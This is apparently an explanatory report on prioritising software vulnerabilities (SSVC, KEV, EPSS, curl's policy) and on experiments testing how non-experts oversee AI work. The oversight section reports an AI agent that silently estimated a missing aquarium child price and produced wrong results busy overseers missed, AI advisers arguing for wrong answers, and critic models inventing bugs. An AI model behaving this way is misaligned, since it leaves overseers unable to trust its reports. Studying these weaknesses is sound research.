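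The next factor is exposure, which is "open" if the system is on the internet or another network where nobody can plausibly restrict access, "controlled" if it is on a network with some working restrictions, and "small" if it is a local program or on a tightly controlled network. No public database records this, so somebody who knows how the organisation has set up its computers has to judge it.

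The third question is whether an attacker can reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets and preparing the attack to delivering it and exploiting the flaw. The answer is "no" if there is an effective barrier at any step. Having to log in is usually one, unless another unrepaired flaw gives the attacker an account. Answering this question from scratch takes expertise, but CISA publishes an answer for every flaw with a CVE number.

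The last question, human impact, combines harm to people's safety with harm to the organisation's work. The impact is "low" if the harm to safety is negligible and the organisation can still perform its essential functions, even if badly. It is "very high" if the harm to safety would be catastrophic or the organisation would fail in its whole purpose. An outside security expert can't answer this question without asking the people who do the work.

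The answers lead to one of four actions:

- **Defer:** do nothing for now. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that many organisations will still want to repair the flaw eventually, perhaps within 90 days.
- **Scheduled:** install the repair during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** install it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- **Immediate:** put all resources into it, and pause normal operations if necessary.

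Of the 72 combinations of answers, seven lead to "defer", 42 to "scheduled", 20 to "out-of-cycle" and only three to "immediate". All three include active exploitation and an open system, so a flaw that nobody has exploited never justifies stopping other work, however severe it is.

CISA's guide leaves out "unknown" as an answer and tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This keeps missing information from holding up the queue, but the result doesn't show which answers were guesses, and someone who reviews the decision later needs to know that.

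### One flaw, two organisations

The flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over the booking server without logging in has a CVSS base score of 9.8, and attackers have begun to use it. The hospital runs the booking system on its public website. A college runs the same version on classroom computers to train receptionists with invented patients. Nobody can reach those computers from outside the classroom.

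| Question | Hospital | College |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Active | Active |
| Exposure | Open | Small |
| Automatable | Yes | Yes |
| Human impact | High: clinics stop and some patients come to minor harm | Low: a lesson goes badly |
| Action | Immediate | Scheduled |

The college and the hospital gave the same answers to the two questions about the flaw but different answers to the two about their own organisation. If both had gone by the score of 9.8, either the college would have cancelled lessons for no good reason or the hospital would have waited for its next maintenance day.

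The hospital's action also depends on what is known about attacks using the flaw. Without any evidence of exploitation or a public method of attack, the result would have been "scheduled". Once somebody published a working attack, it would have risen to "out-of-cycle". The flaw's severity score would not have changed.

The hospital could lower the urgency by taking the booking page off the internet. Exposure would then be "controlled" or "small", and either would change the action to "out-of-cycle". But patients couldn't book online in vaccination week, and the tree, unlike the treatment threshold doctors use, doesn't account for harm caused by the response. Under CISA's guide, analysts record how difficult a repair is, but the difficulty doesn't change the priority.

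The tree also sorts findings into groups without ranking them within a group. If 60 of the supplier's 100 findings come out as "scheduled", the developers still need another way to decide which of the 60 to fix first.

### Known exploitation and forecasts of it

CISA's KEV catalogue is a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. On 6 December 2026, it had 1,814 entries with a due date, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than its count for 2025.

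A flaw on CISA's list deserves attention, but a flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe. The security company Empirical Security has evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, several times the number of entries on the list.

In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ordered civilian federal agencies to base their repair deadlines on whether the flaw is on the list, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. In some cases the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in, because repairing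 the flaw doesn't remove them.

CISA publishes three of the four answers for every flaw with a CVE number, so an agency following the directive has to work out only the exposure. This makes the directive much easier to follow than CERT/CC's tree, but that depends on leaving out human impact, so a hospital's booking site and its canteen menu page would get the same deadline if both were on the internet and had the same flaw.

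The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to SANS ISC, the machine-learning model uses about 1,400 signals, such as published attack code, and anyone can look up a score. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released on 15 June 2026, scores 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect forecast would score 1.

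Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares version 4 with a common rule, which is to repair everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more. An organisation following that rule has to repair 50.7% of all published vulnerabilities. This covers 74.6% of the exploited ones, but only about 6% of the repairs are for flaws that anyone exploits. With EPSS, the organisation can cover the same share by repairing 6% of published vulnerabilities, and 47% of those repairs are for exploited flaws. Empirical Security builds EPSS, so it is evaluating its own product, but the reduction in work is eightfold and would still be substantial if the figures were considerably off.

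Neither the list nor EPSS is much help to the maintainers at the start of the chain, because both cover only published vulnerabilities and most of the 5,087 findings Anthropic has reported are still unpublished. A low EPSS score also doesn't mean a flaw is harmless. EPSS forecasts exploitation anywhere in the world, so an attacker targeting one hospital would barely affect the score.

### curl's choice between public and private reports

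Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub and to use a private tracker only for high and critical ones. Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports, which had left the main maintainers close to exhaustion. Outsiders can help assess the public reports, write fixes and look for similar mistakes in nearby code, though each report still takes as much effort to handle.

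Previously, reporters could send everything privately and leave the rating to the maintainers. Now they have to judge severity before they disclose anything. Posting a serious flaw publicly is a much worse mistake than reporting a minor one privately, because attackers may copy the serious flaw before anyone notices, while maintainers lose only a few minutes asking for a public report of the minor one.

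Stenberg considers this a small risk, because reporters almost never understate a problem. Early evidence supports him. He posted OSS Scanner's 45 findings publicly, and the maintainers rated none higher than Anthropic had. But by the rule of three, 45 cases can't rule out an understatement rate of up to about 7%, and all 45 came from one tool. In Anthropic's comparison, outside firms rated 3% of findings higher than Claude did, so understatement does happen, though it would matter to curl only where it moved a flaw below "high".

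Reporters' past behaviour may also be a poor guide. When all reports went to the same private place, nobody gained by choosing a low rating. Now a reporter who wants public credit quickly has a small reason to choose one. Reporters also rate each flaw separately, so they may publish a minor one that becomes dangerous when combined with another.

The policy still seems reasonable for curl. The maintainers could quickly rate over 90% of past submissions below "high", and a reporter who is unsure can still send a report privately and ask. Stenberg admits that the policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. They may also learn of a flaw well before most users do, because curl sends the details to the CVE catalogue only when it releases the fix, perhaps several weeks later. A project whose minor flaws did more damage, or whose users updated more slowly, would have less reason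 to adopt the policy.

### When the response does harm

A repair can introduce a new flaw, as would have happened if the maintainers had followed the advice in the one reversed finding in OSS Scanner's batch. It can also be incomplete. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a repair, researchers have AI models search it for omissions and similar mistakes, and attackers can do the same. CERT/CC adds that a repaired flaw can return when somebody restores an older version of the software, as would happen if the repair to the hospital's booking system went wrong and the supplier put the old version back.

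Arguing about how to classify a flaw can take longer than repairing it. In the posts alongside *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg describes a bug in how curl checked certain odd website names. The maintainers repaired it on 8 December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE entry, because an attack required a chain of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which handles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, then ruled in curl's favour on 24 June. A needless entry would also have caused trouble, since libcurl runs in about thirty billion places.

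Duplicate reports also take up time, but they show that other people can find the same flaw. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a member of Red Hat's cryptography team who had seen several groups, working independently with language models, report the same flaw while it was still secret. Bachmeyer concludes that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a publicly available model as already public. Keeping such a flaw secret takes extra work and can delay the repair, and an attacker with a similar model may have found it anyway.

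In that discussion, an account selling AI services objected that publishing reports helps attackers and puts more pressure on maintainers. Both sides have a point, and whether to publish should depend on how easily others could find the flaw. Secrecy is probably worth little if three strangers report the flaw in a week, but it may give users more time if one group found it with an unreleased model. Bachmeyer accepts that duplicate reports may show which flaws are easy to find, so a maintainer could use them to move a flaw up the queue, though they are not evidence that it is severe.

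### What the outpatient manager can decide

If a flaw has a CVE number, the outpatient manager can look up whether it is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and its EPSS score. She can check exposure by trying to open the page on her phone without the hospital's Wi-Fi. If it loads, the system is open or at best controlled, and she can ask the IT department which. She already knows what happens to patients when bookings fail. She can then look up the action in CERT/CC's table and tell the supplier whether the repair can wait for the next maintenance day, even if she doesn't understand the flaw.

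She needs a specialist to judge whether an access restriction would stop an attack and whether the fix is safe to install. She also needs help with a flaw that has no CVE number, such as the missing ownership check on the booking page. A security consultant would tell her that changing a number in a web address is a well-known trick, so the answer to the exploitation question is "public PoC" even though nobody has published this flaw. If anyone can register for an account, the consultant would probably add that an attacker could automate the attack.

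The page is open to the internet, so the manager only has to judge the human impact. If she thinks of the leak as an embarrassment, the impact is low and the repair can wait for scheduled maintenance. But the woman hiding from her former husband could be seriously hurt if he learned the time and place of her appointment. If the manager takes that into account, the impact is high and the action becomes "out-of-cycle".

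## What experiments show about non-expert overseers

The outpatient manager rated the leak's human impact as high once she thought of the woman hiding from her former husband. It would help to know how often people in her position get such judgements right. In some experiments, people decide whether a piece of work contains a mistake, and in others they rate how serious a known flaw is. No study appears to have had the same people do both tasks on the same findings, so nobody has directly measured how much harder one is than the other. Scores from separate studies can't be compared either, because guessing whether a flaw exists gives the right answer half the time, while guessing among four severity levels does so only about a quarter of the time.

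### Students and professionals rate the same flaws

Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test of severity judgements, reported in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*. They asked 73 people to rate 30 real software flaws with version 3 of CVSS. Thirty-five were master's students in computer science with no security training, 19 were master's students with three or four years of security training, and 19 were security professionals. The professionals had a median of six years' experience but no university training in security.

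None of the participants had rated flaws with version 3 before. They all attended the same introductory seminar and then had 90 minutes to rate the flaws, or three minutes per flaw, using only a short public description of each. The researchers compared their answers with those of FIRST's expert group, but left out the question about Scope because the experts themselves were arguing about it.

On some questions the untrained students did little better than chance. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018), gives average error rates for each group. Attack Complexity and User Interaction have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The untrained students were wrong 47% of the time on Attack Complexity and 45% on User Interaction. On the same two questions,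 the trained students were wrong 35% and 45% of the time, and the professionals 35% and 28%.

For all seven questions, the 2020 paper compares each group's odds of a mistake with those of the untrained students. The odds are the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one. Someone who is wrong half the time has odds of 1, and lowering those odds by 60% means being wrong about 29% of the time.

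| CVSS question | Students with security training | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 30% lower (may be chance) | 42% lower |
| Attack Complexity | 42% lower | 41% lower |
| Privileges Required | 25% lower (may be chance) | 28% lower |
| User Interaction | No clear difference | 64% lower |
| Confidentiality | 59% lower | 61% lower |
| Integrity | 54% lower | 53% lower |
| Availability | 64% lower | 66% lower |

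Training helped most with the three questions about damage. The professionals had a clear advantage over the trained students only on User Interaction, perhaps because they had seen how real attacks reach people. For example, one flaw in Microsoft Office could be exploited only if someone opened a malicious web page. This wasn't in the description, and only the professionals consistently worked it out.

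Among professionals, years of experience had a clear effect on only two questions: each extra year lowered the odds of a mistake by 14% on User Interaction and 20% on Privileges Required. Professionals who knew more than the basics about attack techniques had roughly half the odds of a mistake on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. These comparisons are only suggestive because they rest on the 13 professionals who described their background.

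The untrained students felt confident about 26% of their ratings, compared with about half for the other two groups. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Confident raters made fewer mistakes about Confidentiality and Integrity, but not clearly fewer on the other questions. In an example the researchers picked at random, an untrained student reported being confident but got all seven questions wrong for a flaw in a Windows fax program.

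Most mistakes were small, such as answering Low where the experts had answered High. Allodi and colleagues describe the final severity scores as only marginally off. This is possible partly because an answer that is too high can offset another that is too low. The experts' answers are also a doubtful standard for judging mistakes, since the professionals in the study by Wunder and colleagues often disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

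The untrained students' results are not evidence that the outpatient manager would do about as well. The students had studied programming, networks and operating systems, so on technical questions they were much closer to the security consultant than to her. Her knowledge of what a leaked appointment could do to a patient would also not have helped with the damage questions. For example, one flaw in Java let an attacker "gain privileges" through a crafted image, and all three groups often underrated the damage. To rate it correctly, they had to know that Java usually runs with extensive rights, so an attacker who takes it over controls nearly everything.

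### Tools, extra details and local conditions

*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) recruited 389 people through two online platforms and gave some of them a tool that highlights telling words in a flaw's description. The tool did not consistently make people's ratings more accurate, whatever their level of expertise. It helped with some questions, including Attack Complexity and Privileges Required, and with flaws in which a program writes outside its memory. People also improved on later tasks, so the tool may be more useful for teaching than for rating. It could make users more confident too, which is a drawback where it doesn't make them more accurate.

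Even relevant information can mislead a reader who lacks the technical knowledge to interpret it. In *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018), 67 students rated flaws with various added details. For one flaw, in a Cisco network device, the added text said that an attack came after authentication on the administrative interface. The attacker only had to be logged in to the network and able to reach that interface, but a reader could easily conclude that the attacker must log in as an administrator.

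Another experiment tested whether people can adapt a severity score to a particular organisation, as the manager did when she raised the importance of confidentiality at her hospital. In *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics*, 29 master's students adjusted scores for networks that had to meet the security rules for handling card payments. They found it significantly harder when the network was divided into separate zones than when all its computers were connected directly. The rater therefore needs to know the organisation's priorities and also see how the layout of its systems affects them. However, the students worked from a description of an invented network, and someone who had run a real one for years might have found this easier.

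### Early experiments with AI critics and assistants

Many more experiments have tested whether people can find mistakes in an AI system's work, often with help from another AI system. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of texts. People who read its criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed.

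For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Running the code may show that a reported bug is invented, but a reviewer has to judge whether a real bug is trivial.

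In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people discuss difficult multiple-choice questions with an unreliable language model. The participants scored higher than both the model alone and people without it. This seemed to show that non-experts could get good answers from a model they could not fully trust.

Later researchers have been less optimistic. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that part of the gain came from people answering when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. But people may have had longer conversations on harder questions,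 so the pattern does not prove that talking to the model did harm.

A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, fits this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both only where people alone did better than the AI alone.

### When checking makes the result worse

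Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

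People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its initial answers.

The published figures show that people lost those four points by introducing more mistakes than they corrected. The 192 people answered 768 questions, of which the model got 576 right and 192 wrong. People gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Their score of 71% means they gave about 545 right answers in total, so they must have got about 103 of the other 576 questions wrong.

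A general rule follows. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the overseer catches, and *r* the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects. Checking increases the number of right answers only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *r* × *a*

In this experiment *a* was 75%, *c* was 37.5% and *r* was about 18%. The left side comes to 9.4% and the right side to 13.4%, so checking did more harm than good.

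The condition is harder to meet when the AI system is more accurate. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Claude findings they reviewed. At that rate, an overseer who caught 37.5% of the false findings would have to reject fewer than 2.3% of the real ones to correct more mistakes than she introduced. This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, but a hospital may prefer to investigate several false reports than dismiss one real leak. It also assumes that the overseer relies on her own judgement. A reproducer can make *c* much higher and *r* much lower, which is a strong reason to ask for one.

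People could partly tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. After the conversation, their odds on the model's answer had risen about 4.5-fold on average when it was right and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people had answered correctly despite the model's initial mistake. In 20, the model had changed its answer and given the right one. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Asking the same thing in different ways can therefore work, though the researchers had recommended such methods to everyone and most of the model's mistakes still went uncorrected.

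Before the conversation began, half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers, written by a language model. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. Overall they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling some people about a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference.

In a second experiment, people read long answers written by GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its answers, but this gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who looks for evidence that a wrong answer is right can often find some. The emergency doctors who compared GPT-4o's flags with a radiology report had an easier task, because they knew which document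 would settle the question.

Both experiments used models that are now old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes but might defend them more persuasively. Recchia and colleagues report that in Khan and colleagues (2024), AI advisers argued for a wrong answer half the time, and people judged less accurately when the adviser was a stronger model.

### Watching what an AI agent did

An overseer may also have to check a long series of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The system describes each step in words and keeps screenshots. The participants worked at a large technology firm and knew how such agents work.

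In the first study, twelve people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve results were wrong. In six cases the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct saving. The agent had recorded what it did, but the record was long and the people were busy. One person saw that the agent was not using the official website and trusted it anyway.

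In the second study, twelve people judged finished tasks using three shorter displays. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. But people's explanations for their mistakes also suggest that the display mattered. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had followed a reasonable plan. A flowchart will show three sensible steps even if the agent goes to the right website, opens the right page and then copies the wrong number.

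The researchers then combined these ideas in a new display and tested it with another group of twelve. The differences reported here are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. People found errors faster (0.65), but their accuracy improved too little to be meaningful (0.18), although with so few participants the study can't rule out a moderate gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who had used the old display (0.85). A manager who introduced such a display and measured only speed and satisfaction would probably think oversight had improved.

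These studies were about whether the result was right, but participants repeatedly had to judge whether a mistake mattered. In another task in the first study, the agent had to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. One person noticed that it had found only five of the six, and thought that was "probably good enough". An expert in web browsers could not settle whether five were enough for someone who wanted the recipes for their own kitchen. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to deal with this in different ways. People are well placed to make such decisions about their own tasks if the agent tells them there is a decision to make. Several people praised the list of assumptions for pointing out these decisions.

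### Four ratings from one AI critique

In these experiments, people could see the AI's answer. An overseer may instead see only a list of problems and have to judge how serious they are overall. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, using a paper that a leading AI conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

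ChatGPT 5.1 read the paper and wrote a critique without giving a score. Four people then used that critique to rate the paper: two AI security researchers, a machine-learning researcher and a doctoral student. They could also read the paper itself, and two did. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6.

Agreement may have improved so much only because everyone had read the same text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the many strengths and weaknesses listed in the critique may have drawn all four people towards middling ratings. If ChatGPT had missed a fatal error, the two who never opened the paper would have had little chance of finding it. Four ratings based on one critique are therefore much weaker evidence than four ratings based on separate readings of the paper.

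The researchers also asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, and it gave an 8. The people and the model had the same list of strengths and weaknesses but reached different conclusions, at least partly because they weighed the points differently. There is no correct score for a paper, so nobody can say who was right.

In the same experiment, ChatGPT read the original reviewers' comments without their scores and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. It inferred a 6 for the reviewer who had given a 3. ChatGPT may have misread the comments, or the reviewer may have given a harsh score but written only mild criticism. A conference chair could usefully follow up on such a mismatch without knowing which explanation is correct.

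All four people found the work easier than ordinary reviewing. Three thought it improved their review, and one thought it made their review worse. This was a feasibility study of a single paper, so it shows that the procedure can work but not that it leads to better decisions.

### Whether AI can supply the missing judgement

Non-experts who struggle to judge how much a finding matters could ask another AI system to do it. Researchers have tested this with research proposals, where a reviewer has to judge a problem's importance before anyone runs the experiment.

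In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected expert opinions on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, where 50% would be chance. After discussion, it was 68% for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence. The final test keeps only strongly held judgements in which the two proposals' scores differ by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

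The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. That is barely distinguishable from guessing, since tossing a coin for 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one followed it.

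Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. However, the test has too few pairs to reliably rank one model above another.

TASTE measures agreement with experts. It doesn't measure whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects. A model that disagrees with the experts could be right, though there is no evidence that this is happening. The 53% figure also means that the experts were close to chance on proposals in general. They had a clear view on the final pairs, and models did poorly even on those.

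The models did much better when there was a definite flaw to find. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers and used a language model to plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words, and the edit changed about 2% of the text. The AI system being tested then had to pick the sounder version. It saw each of the 1,858 pairs once in each order and scored a point only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%.

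Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, which is a good result because the researchers had left out the pairs that a group of models found easy. But the order of the two versions affected many models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

For pairs that Opus 4.6 judged correctly in only one order, its explanation of the correct judgment accurately described the planted flaw 92% of the time. It could therefore find the flaw and still prefer the flawed version when the order was reversed. In one published example, a model said that leaving failures out of a success rate "raises a red flag". With the versions swapped, it praised the same omission for isolating the effect that the experiment was meant to measure.

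In other cases a model criticised both versions but could not tell which criticism was decisive. Some models preferred the flawed version because it was more detailed or followed common practice. All of these models misjudged importance, as did the language models that overrated software flaws in the tests by Feng, Li and Zhang.

Telling the models that one version contained a flaw made them considerably more accurate on a set of 896 difficult pairs, and naming the type of flaw helped further. But an overseer usually has only one proposal and doesn't know whether it has a flaw. When Opus 5 scored each proposal separately, it gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

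People also disagreed about which flaws mattered. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 of the pairs and rejected 44 as invalid or ambiguous. In most of those 44, they agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse, and some saw it as a reasonable alternative. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid, so some of the answers counted as the models' mistakes may be defensible opinions.

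For now, a non-expert can reasonably ask an AI system to look for a specific kind of flaw, or to compare two versions twice, with their order reversed the second time. If the answer changes with the order, she knows not to rely on it. She has much less reason to trust a model's answer about which of several real problems matters most.

### What these experiments leave out

The word "non-expert" covers very different people in these studies:

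| Study | Participants | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Allodi and colleagues | Computer science students | Security training |
| Recchia and colleagues | People recruited online | Knowledge of law, medicine or Lojban |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Employees of a technology firm | Time to retrace the agent's steps |
| Wang and colleagues | AI researchers | In two cases, a reading of the paper |

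None of the people in these experiments resembles the outpatient manager, who lacks technical knowledge but has years of experience of the place where the flaw occurs. The students rating software flaws had a short description but no hospital to consider, and the people answering legal questions had no actual client. The experiments therefore measure how people cope without expertise, but hardly test what they can contribute from their own knowledge. The people in the first Magentic-UI study came closest, because they also ran a task they chose themselves and were the best judges of what they wanted from it.

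The participants also had little time, though this is less artificial than it seems, since experts typically spend three minutes per flaw when assigning CVSS scores from a description. curl's security team spent far longer, some hours, on the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported. Participants also usually couldn't run a test, phone the supplier or wait until the next day, which are some of the most useful things a real overseer can do.

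Planted flaws cause a different problem. A researcher who inserts a bug has already decided that it is a mistake, and usually that it matters, so the participant only has to find it. Participants who know the experiment is about errors may also search harder than they would at work, where report after report may be correct. The models scored better when they had the information that a flaw was present, which suggests how large this effect could be, although people may respond differently.

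A direct comparison would need the same overseers to do both tasks on the same findings. Researchers could give a group of hospital managers forty reports, half of them false, and let the managers run a reproducer for each. They could then tell the managers which reports were real and ask how severe each flaw was at their own hospital. The first set of answers would be easy to mark, because the researchers would know which flaws existed. To mark the severity ratings, they would have to rely on a panel of experts, who might disagree, or wait to see what harm the flaws did.
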